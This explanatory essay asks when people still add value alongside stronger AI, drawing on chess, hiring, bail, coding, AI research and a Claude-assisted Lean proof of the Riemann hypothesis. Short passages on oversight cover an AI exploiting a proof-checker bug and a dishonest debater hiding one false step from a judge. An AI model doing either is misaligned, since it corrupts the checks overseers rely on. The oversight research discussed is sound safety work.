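Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd world correspondence championship, describes examples from his own games in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023). In one game, the engines of the time favoured castling, which kept White a pawn ahead but led to an endgame that Black could hold by blocking the dark squares. Edwards moved a rook instead and won a different endgame. The engines had not searched far enough ahead to tell the two endgames apart. In 2017 he beat the reigning Russian correspondence champion with a new opening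 move that a human had thought of and a computer had checked.

In the world championship final, Edwards tried his most ambitious plan, manoeuvring for 37 moves until his opponent had to push a particular pawn. He believed he could force the pawn forward again, but only by playing more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which makes the game a draw under the rules. He tried something else, and the game was drawn anyway. Edwards won the title with only two more wins than losses, and one of the wins came from a clerical error. He thought neural-network engines had transformed correspondence chess within about two years, and that such slow manoeuvres might be the main hope people had left.

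Since then, wins have become even rarer. By August 2026, players had finished 54% of the games in the 34th championship final, all of them draws, according to the International Correspondence Chess Federation's *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2026). In *Not all draws are the same*, Nickel (2025) says that about 98% of games in many tournaments are draws.

These draws do not show that people have stopped contributing. Most experts believe that chess is a draw if neither side makes a serious mistake, so when both sides play almost perfectly, a useful human partner and a useless one will get nearly the same results. Better players draw more even without computers. According to The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022), 75% of the games had a winner when Wilhelm Steinitz became the first world champion in 1886, compared with under 25% of the slow games in Magnus Carlsen's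 five championship matches.

If 98% of games are drawn and the better team wins the rest, it scores 51%, a lead of only about 7 Elo points. A tournament of 13 players and 78 games would then have one or two wins, too few to tell whose judgment was helping. A player who only copied the engine would also draw almost every game.

The fact that people still play is not good evidence that they improve on their engines' moves. Entries for the preliminary stage of the world championship rose by nearly 23% in 2026, while no one won a game in the final. People may play because they enjoy the research or want a title.

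Players have looked for ways to make differences in skill visible again. In November 2025, a tournament began testing a scoring system devised by Venceslav Rutar, a retired physicist, in which a player who draws with more material left on the board gets 3 points and the opponent gets 1. *ICCF tries to value draws*, a forum discussion, describes others trying preset openings like those used in engine contests. Openings that gave one side a harder position to defend could help measure what people add, but the test would also need the same engine to play on the same hardware with and without a person. Correspondence tournaments don't include this comparison because their rules require players to decide their own moves.

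### A simulated centaur

Shoresh and Loewenstein avoided the problem of draws by using weaker programs. In place of a person they used Maia, a program trained on human games to play like a good club player. They paired it with Leela, which had learned only by playing against itself. When the two suggested different moves, a third program, the selector, chose between them. Each team played 1,000 games against a version of Stockfish, and its score was its wins plus half its draws, divided by the number of games.

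They began with a version of Leela about as strong as Maia.

| How the team chose its moves | Score |
|---|---|
| Leela alone | 0.35 |
| Maia alone | 0.40 |
| A chess expert (a stronger Stockfish) chose | 0.48 to 0.50 |
| A selector trained on the team's results chose | 0.54 |
| A near-ideal selector chose | 0.80 |

Letting the expert search more deeply hardly improved the team. At its strongest, the expert would have scored 0.94 against the same opponent if it had chosen its own moves, but the team it directed scored only about 0.50. Shoresh and Loewenstein think this was because the expert evaluated each move as if it would play the rest of the game itself, when Maia and Leela would be suggesting the later moves.

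The trained selector did better without access to the suggested moves. It had learned from the results of earlier games to predict from the position which partner the team should trust. This supports the centaur players who said that they had to know their engine's weaknesses, but the knowledge may be hard to put into words. An experiment in 1982 had found that people were better than machines at positions that called for long-term judgment and worse at tactical ones. Shoresh and Loewenstein found no single feature of the position, such as the number of pieces or the freedom of the king, that explained much of the selector's choices. When they trained a simple weighted sum of such features to choose instead, it picked the same partner whatever the position.

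They then kept Maia the same and paired it with three successively stronger versions of Leela, against opponents of matching strength. The expert and the trained selector both still improved on Leela alone with the first version, but neither did with the other two. The near-ideal selector improved on Leela alone at every level, mostly by choosing Leela and switching to Maia at a few decisive moments.

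The override formula predicts much the same, because a selector has to be more discerning as the stronger partner improves. The experiment also shows that the remaining opportunities can be valuable but nearly impossible to find.

The score of 0.80 overstates what a real person could contribute, however, because the near-ideal selector knew exactly how the opponent would reply. It played out each suggested move in a simulation and picked the one that led to the better result. With that much foresight, it might also have gained a lot from choosing between two different engines, so its score does not show that the human-like partner was especially useful. The experiment also did not test real people, who could have questioned an engine or proposed a move that neither program had suggested.

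Even engines that beat every human have weaknesses. Shoresh and Loewenstein mention chess problems that people can reason out but that are difficult for superhuman programs. In Go, they cite Wang, Gleave and colleagues, who trained a program to exploit the weaknesses of a superhuman one. The trained program beat the superhuman one but lost easily to humans. A person who knew about such a weakness could gain a lot by overriding the engine in a few cases. This advantage lasts only until developers fix the weakness or another program learns to detect it, as Zahavy's combined system did with some of the chess puzzles.

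### Learning from the stronger machine

People can also learn from a stronger engine and then play better without it. Of the three scores, this raises H. Kasparov wrote that chess software gave children a top-level opponent at home and let countries with few coaches produce prodigies. Bobby Fischer's 1958 record for the youngest grandmaster stood until 1991, but players had beaten it twenty more times by 2010. Easy access to millions of recorded games probably also contributed.

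Go is a useful comparison because the machine's victory came suddenly. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin and colleagues (2023) used a strong Go program to judge more than 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021. The quality of the moves improved markedly after superhuman programs arrived. Players also made more moves that nobody had recorded before, and these new moves were better than earlier ones had been when they were new. This is a comparison over time, not an experiment, but the timing makes it likely that the programs caused much of the change.

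Schut and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, extracted patterns of play from inside AlphaZero to teach to people. They kept those that were missing from human games and that another program could learn. Four leading grandmasters tried puzzles based on these patterns, studied AlphaZero's solutions and then did better on new puzzles. Four people are too few to establish how large the effect is, but even players near the limit of human skill seem able to learn from a machine that has gone beyond it.

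This evidence doesn't show that people are catching up with the machines, and a grandmaster who has studied with an engine still loses to it. Such study could make the grandmaster a better judge of the engine's suggestions, but it could also make the grandmaster's mistakes more like the engine's. Kasparov observed that people were starting to play more like computers, and the theory of error correlation implies that a partner who thinks like the engine can add less to its play.

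### How far chess can stand in for other work

In some respects, chess understates how useful people would be elsewhere. The engine has the full position, so the player has no private information to add, as a doctor might after talking to a patient. The rules also fix the goal, so the player does not have to choose it. Hidden cards do not necessarily give people a larger role, because a poker program given the same hand as its human partner has the same information about the cards. Cowen cited a claim that freestyle teams could not beat the machine at poker either.

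Other features of chess make it easier to work with an engine. Every game has a clear result, so players can find out within hours whether overruling the engine works. They can test the same position on several engines as often as they like, and the engine isn't trying to mislead them. A manager who overrules an AI's business plan may wait years for the result and still not know what the plan would have achieved.

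Chess also has a ceiling at perfect play, and the best engines seem to be close to it. Work such as scientific research may leave far more room above the human level. Two AI systems could both be much better at such work than any person and still differ greatly from each other, so a human partner's contribution would be easier to measure than in chess, though not necessarily larger.

The timing in chess is the hardest part to apply to other tools. Centaurs, teams of a human and an engine, were still winning tournaments 11 years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, but by 2017 an engine alone had won a large one. People could therefore still improve on an engine's play for one or two decades, roughly the interim Licklider hoped for in 1960. The length of that period depended on how quickly chess engines improved. In the health conversations that OpenAI tested, doctors stopped improving on the model's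 replies after only seven months.

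## Evidence from workplaces

In many jobs, a program makes a recommendation that a person can overrule. Some of these programs predict better than their users. Employers and courts record what happens when people overrule the program, so researchers can study experienced people making real decisions. Researchers could not do this in most of the laboratory experiments, in which doctors often rejected an AI's correct diagnoses.

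However, when the person and the program disagree about someone, the records often lack the outcome that would show which was right. A firm learns how long someone would stay in a job only if it hires them, and a court learns whether a defendant will turn up for trial only if a judge releases them.

### Managers who overrule a hiring test

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2017) studied 15 firms that hired for a simple service job, similar to data entry or call-centre work. Applicants answered a long online questionnaire, and an algorithm rated them green, yellow or red, based on which answers had been associated with good performance in the past. The firms encouraged managers to use the ratings but let them hire whoever they preferred.

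The researchers mainly judged hires by how long they stayed. Turnover was expensive because the typical worker left after 99 days, several weeks of which were paid training. The firms introduced the test at different sites at different times, so the researchers could compare hiring with and without it. Workers hired with the test stayed about 25% longer, so the managers chose better with the tool.

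Managers would probably have chosen better still if they had overruled the test less. The researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired a yellow applicant over a green one, or a red applicant over a yellow or green one. On average, managers made 22% of the exceptions they could have made. Among managers at the same site with similar applicants, those whose exception rate was a standard deviation higher made hires who stayed about 6% less time. Sites where managers made more exceptions also gained less from the test.

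A manager who made an exception might have noticed something in the interview that the test could not measure. If so, the person hired should have stayed longer than the applicant passed over would have. The two can be compared only when the applicant passed over was also hired, which sometimes happened a month or more later. Green applicants first passed over for a red one stayed 14% longer than the red one, and yellow applicants first passed over for a red one stayed 12% longer. Green applicants first passed over for a yellow one stayed 4% longer, but that difference could be due to chance.

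This comparison covers only the applicants who were still available later, and they may differ from the rest. The records also left out job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had declined would seem to have overruled the test. But the results were similar when Hoffman and colleagues looked only at cases with at least as many green applicants as jobs. They also found no sign that managers were choosing faster workers over more loyal ones, since workers hired as exceptions did not get more done per hour at the firms that measured it.

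No firm in the study hired strictly by the test, so the study has no measure of how well the test would have done alone. The results suggest that managers who often overruled the test should have done so less, but a well-informed manager may still have been right to make a few exceptions.

### Judges who overrule a risk score

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, estimated how well a bail algorithm would have done without judges. They studied 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large American city between 2016 and 2020. The algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing court and of being rearrested before trial, and recommended detaining the riskiest defendants, about 16% of the total. The judges overruled 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain.

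The law required these judges to release most defendants while keeping misconduct (missed court dates and new arrests) as low as possible, and to consider nothing else, which gives a clear standard for scoring their decisions. But a strict judge will see less misconduct than a lenient one because she releases fewer people. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if the 80% with the lowest risk scores had gone free instead.

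Some of that 80% had stayed in jail because the judge had disagreed with the algorithm. To estimate what they would have done if released, the researchers used the decisions of other judges. The judges worked in rotating shifts, so defendants were assigned to them almost at random, and each judge saw much the same mix of people. To illustrate the researchers' method with invented numbers, suppose that, among defendants below a certain risk score, judges who release 80% see misconduct from 14% of those they release, and judges who release 90% see it from 15%. Extending the line suggests that the figure would be 16% if everyone below that score were released. Without a step like this, the data would have been compatible with anything from 0% to 98% of the judges doing worse than the algorithm.

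Angelova and colleagues found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have done alone. On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%, higher than it would have been under the algorithm at the same release rates. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done at least as well by choosing their overrides at random.

The other 10% did better than the algorithm. They had about as many years of experience as their colleagues and overruled it about as often for defendants who looked similar on the factors it used. They seem to have differed in using information that the algorithm ignored. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. After police arrested some other released defendant for a serious violent crime, the weaker judges also tended to overreact by detaining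 more low-risk people, with no detectable benefit.

The better judges fit the theory about knowing something the tool does not, but their advantage may not last. The judges usually decided before the hearing, from a written report, and hearings lasted less than five minutes, so most of what they knew was on paper. The algorithm was a simple points system that left out much of the report, and a newer one could read all of it.

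A court would also find it hard to let only the judges who improve on the algorithm overrule it. The estimates showed roughly what share of judges did better, but generally not which ones. Putting judges under more pressure does not seem to help either. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), the same researchers found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. They soon went back to their old habits, and misconduct hardly changed.

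### Why AI advice helped weak support workers and hurt weak entrepreneurs

If a tool is better than some of its users and no better than others, the weaker users should gain most. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) found this among 5,172 customer-support workers at a large software company. During text chats with customers, an AI suggested replies that the workers could use, edit or ignore. Workers solved about 15% more problems an hour with the AI. The least skilled and least experienced gained about 30%, while the best got slightly faster and the quality of their work slipped a little. Workers with two months' experience and the AI did about as well as those with more than six months' experience and no AI.

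The AI had learned from earlier conversations, including those of the company's best workers. It therefore gave newcomers the kind of advice an expert colleague might give, while much of its advice to experts was already familiar to them. Workers kept some of the benefit when the system was down, so they had apparently learned from the suggestions as well as copied them.

Otis and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, found the opposite among 640 small-business owners in Kenya. Some owners, chosen at random, could ask an AI mentor based on GPT-4 for advice over WhatsApp, while the others received a standard business guide. Over five months the mentor made no detectable difference on average. But owners whose businesses had been doing well did about 15% better with it, and those whose businesses had been doing badly did about 8% worse.

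The two groups of owners asked similar questions and got similar advice. Otis and colleagues trace the difference to which suggestions they chose and how they carried them out. The mentor might tell a struggling grocer to cut prices, advertise or stock something new, each of which is reasonable for some shops. A good trader will know that her customers come for the opening hours and won't notice a lower price, while a weaker one may cut prices and lose his profit.

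The support workers had much less to decide. The customer supplied the question, the AI proposed a complete answer based on the company's products, and the worker soon learned whether it had solved the problem. The biology novices had a similar advantage over the people seeking medical advice. Less skilled users seem to gain most when the tool does the whole job, and may even do worse than they would without it when it leaves the hard choice to them.

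This explanation rests on an after-the-fact comparison of two very different studies, so it needs a direct test. Researchers could give the AI mentor a shop's accounts and have it recommend a single course of action. If the explanation is right, the weaker owners should then gain more, though they would be contributing less themselves.

### Software and AI research

Programmers have taken up AI faster than almost anyone else, and evidence about them goes out of date within months. In early 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial with 16 experienced developers working on open-source software they knew well. For each of 246 tasks, METR decided at random whether the developers could use AI. They took 19% longer on the tasks where AI was allowed. They had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them about 20% faster.

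METR repeated the experiment with newer tools and published results in February 2026. Developers who had also been in the earlier trial now took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took about 4% less, though either result could be due to chance. METR thought the true gain was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for part of a paid study, and some left out the tasks they expected it to help with most. The experiment was therefore missing data, much as the hiring and bail records were, because METR could only measure tasks that people were willing to do without AI.

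Since then the main evidence has come from AI companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote much of the code, and engineers directed and reviewed the work. Anthropic added that counting lines of code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In an October 2026 securities filing, it said Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code in September.

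Claude's share of research as a whole was much smaller than its share of coding. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of its research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models. A person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026).

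Anthropic's 26% is based on who led a piece of research, while Google's 88% is based on whether a person had any real part in a change to the code, so the remaining 74% at Anthropic isn't comparable with Google's 88%. Someone who writes one sentence of instructions and someone who rewrites half of the program might both count towards the 88%.

### How much faster the research goes

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looks at the results of the work instead of who did it. After 11 weeks of studying internal data and interviewing staff, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times and its tentative estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the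 acceleration.

By these figures, AI makes the research roughly 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase, the pace without that extra help would have been 1.2. This estimate is compatible with Anthropic's statement in August that AI was making its research significantly faster but probably not yet twice as fast, as reported in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

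METR also looked at what AI could do without people. Anthropic's staff told METR that research advanced mainly through people using AI rather than through fully autonomous work, although there were signs that autonomous work would soon matter more. According to Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, METR concluded that AI alone cannot yet make the most important contributions to training a model (quoted in ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). People with AI therefore still seemed to outdo AI alone in AI research in October 2026.

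The size of the speed-up is much less certain than its existence. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's estimates run from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and fall to 1.4 if other companies' models are included. The benchmarks also consist mostly of tasks with clear answers, and AI may be improving faster on these than in general.

There is also some dispute about how much of the credit belongs to AI. METR was confident that the cause was not faster growth in the computing power used to train models, but researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the pace of software progress is proportional to

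labour^0.55 × research computing^0.45

If only labour had grown, doubling the pace would have taken 3.5 times as much labour. If labour and computing power had both doubled, the pace would also have doubled, and nearly half of the increase would have been due to the computers that ran the experiments. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more computing power, and that allowing for this brings AI's share of the acceleration below 50%. But some of that extra computing power would be an indirect effect of AI, since the company would have had less use for it without AI.

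Anthropic's staff gave far higher figures. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that those using the company's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. By the formula above, 12 times the labour would mean 3.9 times the pace with no extra computing, which is above METR's range. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. They came from informal polls, and one person's speed-up does not carry over to the whole company if the work waits for a computer or a colleague. The developers in the 2025 trial had also been wrong about their own speed.

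The amount of code is a better clue, but it is hard to tell from it how much more research gets done. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher giving his own view, calculates that eight times as much code implies that Anthropic's researchers were more than twice as productive, provided the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, estimates that coding and debugging were only about a third of a software engineer's job to begin with. If that third took no time and the rest stayed the same, the whole job would go 1.5 times as fast. Kwa's figure can be higher because people who can produce code with little effort may change how they work, for example by running experiments that used to be too much trouble to program.

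### Why people still have a part in the work

Even when people still do a large share of the work, they may not be improving it. They may be there only because a rule requires them or because nobody has yet reorganised the work to do without them.

Narayanan argues mostly for the first of these in AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), the text of a talk he gave that summer. He says AI speeds up writing code, but people still decide what to build and must understand it well enough to answer for it. He expects these parts of the job to grow. His team also found that the accuracy of leading models rose sharply over about two years, while their reliability, which includes whether they succeed every time at tasks they can do, rose by only five or ten percentage points. A person who catches unpredictable failures improves the result, even if the AI usually writes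 better code.

Bail is closer to the second case. The law requires a judge to decide, and most judges make the results worse by the law's own measure, the misconduct rate. The rule may still be justified, because a defendant can appeal to a judge's reasons and the public can hold a judge responsible, and the misconduct rate doesn't measure either benefit.

Narayanan also describes a well-known precedent for the third possibility, the electrification of factories. Factory owners first put an electric generator where the steam engine had been and gained little. They took about 40 years to work out that electric power could go wherever it was needed, and to rearrange factories around the assembly line. Narayanan thinks the same kind of change has hardly begun with AI. Anthropic's move from under 1% to 26% in six months looks much faster, but either better models or reorganised work could have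 produced it.

To help tell these explanations apart, a company could randomly assign half of a set of similar jobs to AI alone and half to AI with people, then have reviewers score the results without knowing which were which. It could also track the human share while the model stays the same.

| Why people still take part | AI alone, compared with AI and people | Human share while the model stays the same |
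|---|---|---|
| They improve the work | Worse results | Stays about the same |
| A rule requires them | Similar or better results | Stays the same until the rule changes |
| Nobody has reorganised the work | Similar or better results, once the process suits AI | Falls |

The comparison would have to use a process designed for AI working alone. If only three engineers know the instructions for a job, removing them will ruin the results, even though writing the instructions down might have been enough to replace them. Reviewers would also need to weight errors by the harm they do, and look at enough jobs to include rare disasters. To avoid causing a disaster, the company could have the AI complete its own version of each job without using the results.

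Ordinary work records could provide some of the same information more cheaply. Each time a person changes an AI's work, a reviewer could compare the two versions and count how many errors the person corrected and how many they introduced, as with the doctors' overrides. The reviewer could also check how often people approve the AI's work unchanged and how long they spend on it, since someone who approves it after four seconds is probably only doing so to satisfy a rule.

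AI companies have most of these records, and outsiders see little of them. METR had unusually good access at Anthropic, but before publication the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing exactly what was driving the speed-up could show other developers how to go faster.

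## Checking work one could not have done

To count the errors people correct in an AI's work, a reviewer must be able to tell right answers from wrong ones. Somebody could do this on most of the tasks so far, because researchers had an answer key, each chess game had a result, and the people firms hired either stayed or left. When a tool is stronger than anyone who might review its work, there may be no answer key. A user who accepts everything will still gain if the tool is right, but won't know whether it is unless people can check work they could not have done themselves.

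### Answers that are easier to check than to find

Suppose someone wants to find two smaller numbers that multiply to give 8,633. The obvious method is to divide it by each prime number in turn. The first 23 primes, from 2 to 83, all leave a remainder, but the 24th, 89, divides it exactly and gives 97. Anyone given this answer can check it with a single multiplication.

The gap between finding factors and checking them grows quickly with the size of the number. Finding the factors of an eight-digit number this way can take more than 1,200 divisions, while checking them by hand takes 16 single-digit multiplications instead of 4. With 200 digits, the check takes about 10,000 of these small steps, which a computer does in an instant, but finding the factors takes a great deal of computing even with much better methods.

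People can therefore reject every wrong factorisation and accept every right one, however bad they are at finding factors. The tool doesn't have to be reliable. If it is right only one time in ten and its attempts are independent, 50 attempts will include a right answer more than 99% of the time, and the user can identify it by checking.

However, multiplying the factors checks only what the user thought to ask. The answer 1 × 8,633 passes the same test and is useless. If the tool instead reports that 8,629 is prime, the user has no factors to multiply and has to repeat all 24 divisions or ask for some other kind of evidence. Similarly, a critic can show that a business plan has a flaw by pointing to it, but usually can't point to anything that would show the plan has none.

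| Kind of work | How people can check it | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Factorisation | Multiply the factors | Whether the answer is any use |
| Formal proof | Run a proof-checking program | Whether the formal statement says what people meant |
| Computer program | Run it on test cases | Faults in cases nobody thought to test |
| Choice of research project | Wait for the results | What the rejected projects would have found |
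| Long-term strategy | Wait, perhaps for years | What another strategy would have achieved |

Barak and Edelman also distinguish work that people can judge on its own from long-term strategy.

When answers are easy to check, people can safely use ones they could never have found, so they still do better with the tool than without it. But checking does not usually make a person and the tool together better than the tool alone, because the tool can run the same check. For example, a model that can factorise a 200-digit number can also multiply the factors to confirm its answer.

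### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Mathematicians had tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years. It concerns a function that Bernhard Riemann connected to the distribution of prime numbers:

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

Here s is a complex number, with a real part and an imaginary part. The sum has a finite value when the real part is greater than 1, and mathematicians extend the function in a standard way to every other value of s except 1. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Riemann proposed in 1859 that all its other zeros have a real part of ½, which would mean that the primes are spread about as evenly as they could be.

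On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he found with Claude. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes his account in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge had been combining two quite different ideas in a simplified setting. He says he guided the work "to the right situation" by analogy with that setting, and that Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line".

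Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* describes one step of the claimed proof. In 1969, Sergei Stepanov proved a similar statement in a simpler setting, using a calculus technique that fails for whole numbers. Alpöge says he replaced that technique with transformations applied one after another, and he credits Claude with working out how many the proof needed.

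Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that many mathematicians see the proof as a preview of "centaur science", in which people and machines discover what neither could alone. That would be complementarity, but confirming it requires knowing what Claude would have done without Alpöge, and his account gives only the joint result. His guidance may have been essential, or it may have saved Claude some time.

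The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. A machine-generated draft in ordinary mathematical writing was more than 250,000 pages long, and Alpöge considered it unreadable. Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's last theorem is 129 pages long, and mathematicians needed months to verify it, according to Anthropic. At the same rate per page, Alpöge's draft would take them centuries.

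Computers needed about a day to check the proof. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all 175,187 files compiled without errors. One independent program checked the entire proof in just under 28 minutes. Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, a coding agent made by the company whose model had helped find the proof. That connection matters less because dozens of other people also compiled the code and got the same exported file.

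Lean's checking program has had bugs, like any other software. But programmers have written versions of it in several languages, and two versions are unlikely to share a bug, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* concludes that the proof could be wrong only if all the checkers had unnoticed bugs.

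Some people had also wondered whether an AI might exploit a bug in the checker instead of finding a real proof. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, says he has not seen an agent try this unless asked. But AI had become very good at finding such bugs, so he had written a checker that comes with its own formal proof of correctness. The people who verified Alpöge's proof used this checker among others. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they also worked from an inert export of the proof, so malicious code in the original files could not have interfered. The check therefore did not depend on trusting either Alpöge or Claude.

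### What people still had to judge

A proof checker confirms that an argument proves the statement at the top of the file. People have to decide whether that statement correctly expresses the Riemann hypothesis. Suppose the statement were only that every zero of the zeta function *whose real part is greater than 1* has a real part of ½. This is true because the function has no zeros there, which mathematicians have known for well over a century. A proof of it would pass every checker but add nothing to our knowledge of prime numbers.

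*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) addresses this possibility first. The statement came from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts in number theory had vetted it. Two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement. Loeffler and Stoll had described the formal statement more than a year earlier in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), so nobody could have adjusted it to suit this proof.

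A proof can also go wrong by assuming too much. For example, someone who adds the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom can prove it in one line. Sutherland's checks showed that the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms.

People therefore had to judge only a short statement and its definitions, rather than seventeen million lines. They could do this because mathematicians had long agreed on what the hypothesis meant, and volunteers had spent years building the library used to express it. Most work people give to AI has no such statement. A company could ask for a plan that raises profits without hurting its customers, but writing down exactly what counts as hurting them might be harder than making the plan.

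Without a formal proof, even a much shorter argument can be hard to check. In August 2026, Alpöge announced a result about the geometry of the six-dimensional sphere in a nearly 100-page paper he had written using Claude. Mohammed Abouzaid, a Stanford geometer, called the paper "so poorly written", according to Quanta Magazine. Other results need little explanation. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* that an AI model's answer to a problem from 1939 appeared on a Sunday afternoon in July, and that mathematicians had verified it by the next morning.

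Checking a proof is also different from understanding it. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich said that he did not yet understand the proof, but that the computer was "way pickier than I am" (Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*). Alpöge admitted that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out and that his description of them might make no sense. If mathematicians master the argument, they will be better at mathematics without the tool too. Until then, they know that the theorem is true but would struggle to say which of Claude's ideas to try on another problem. They also have many other results to study. Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* reports that hundreds of long-standing problems had been solved since September, leaving thousands of pages of AI-generated proofs.

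Writers disagree somewhat about how far the result carries over to other work. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, who thinks the methods should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including the work of improving AI. *Understanding AI* raises the possibility that the skill may not extend far beyond mathematics and programming. These views are compatible. An easy check helps developers train a model, because they can automatically reward right answers, and it helps users rely on the model afterwards. Where no such check exists, the model may improve more slowly, and people will find it harder to tell how good it has become.

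### Experiments on judging a stronger system

Researchers need to know the right answers to score how well people supervise a stronger AI. One solution is to choose a task that experts can do, give it to people who can't, and use the experts' answers only for marking. Researchers call this "sandwiching" because the AI's ability lies between the participants' and the experts'.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran an early version with exam questions and questions about long texts that participants had too little time to read. Neither the participants nor the model did well alone. People who could chat with the model, knowing it was unreliable, did substantially better than either. The participants and the model clearly complemented each other, but experts could already do everything the model was attempting. The participants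 and the model also both made many mistakes, so each had plenty of room to improve on the other's answers.

Another approach is to have two copies of a strong model argue for different answers while a person judges. An honest model can point out its opponent's mistakes, so the judge doesn't have to find them. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested this with two-choice questions about stories that the debaters could read and the judges could not. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% from the question alone. The accuracy of weaker models acting as judges rose from 48% to 76%.

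The debaters could quote from the story, and a program marked whether each quotation was genuine. This gave the judges one easy, dependable check on models that had much more information than they did. But most of the judges could presumably have answered the questions if they had read the story. A judge of a stronger system may have all the information and still be unable to follow the reasoning. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested both situations with models as judges in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Debate helped when the debaters had a text the judge could not see. On other tasks, such as mathematics, the results were mixed compared with letting the judge answer directly.

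Debate also requires that flaws be easy to point out. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano, who were then studying debate at OpenAI, described a case in which they aren't. A dishonest debater may give a long argument in which one step out of hundreds is wrong, without anyone knowing which. The honest debater can say that the conclusion is false but can't show the judge where the argument fails. A judge who trusts any argument that survives criticism will accept this one, and a judge who distrusts all such arguments will reject sound ones too.

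OpenAI also trained a model to find faults in computer code. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) had people insert subtle bugs into code and describe them, then trained the model on these examples. On code with naturally occurring mistakes, raters preferred the model's critiques to those of paid human reviewers 63% of the time. The model caught more bugs than the human reviewers but reported some that did not exist. People working with the model caught about as many bugs as it did alone and made fewer false reports. Their main contribution was therefore to reject bad criticisms. This is often easier than finding bugs, because a critique points to the line to check.

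### What happens as the gap widens

By 2025, AI was often better than the people who were supposed to check it, both at the work and at checking it. Jain and colleagues studied people and an AI judging whether factual claims in a model's answers were true. Using the AI's rating when it was confident and a human's when it was not was more accurate than relying on either alone.

They also gave the human raters different kinds of help. Raters who saw the AI's verdict, confidence and explanation relied on the AI too much. Those who saw only the search results and other evidence it had found relied on it more appropriately. People can check evidence for themselves, whereas seeing a verdict mostly encourages them to agree with it.

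Jain and colleagues' method depends on the AI being less confident when it is wrong. Xu and colleagues tested a much stronger model that was no less confident when it was wrong, which helps explain why combining its answers with people's produced almost no gain.

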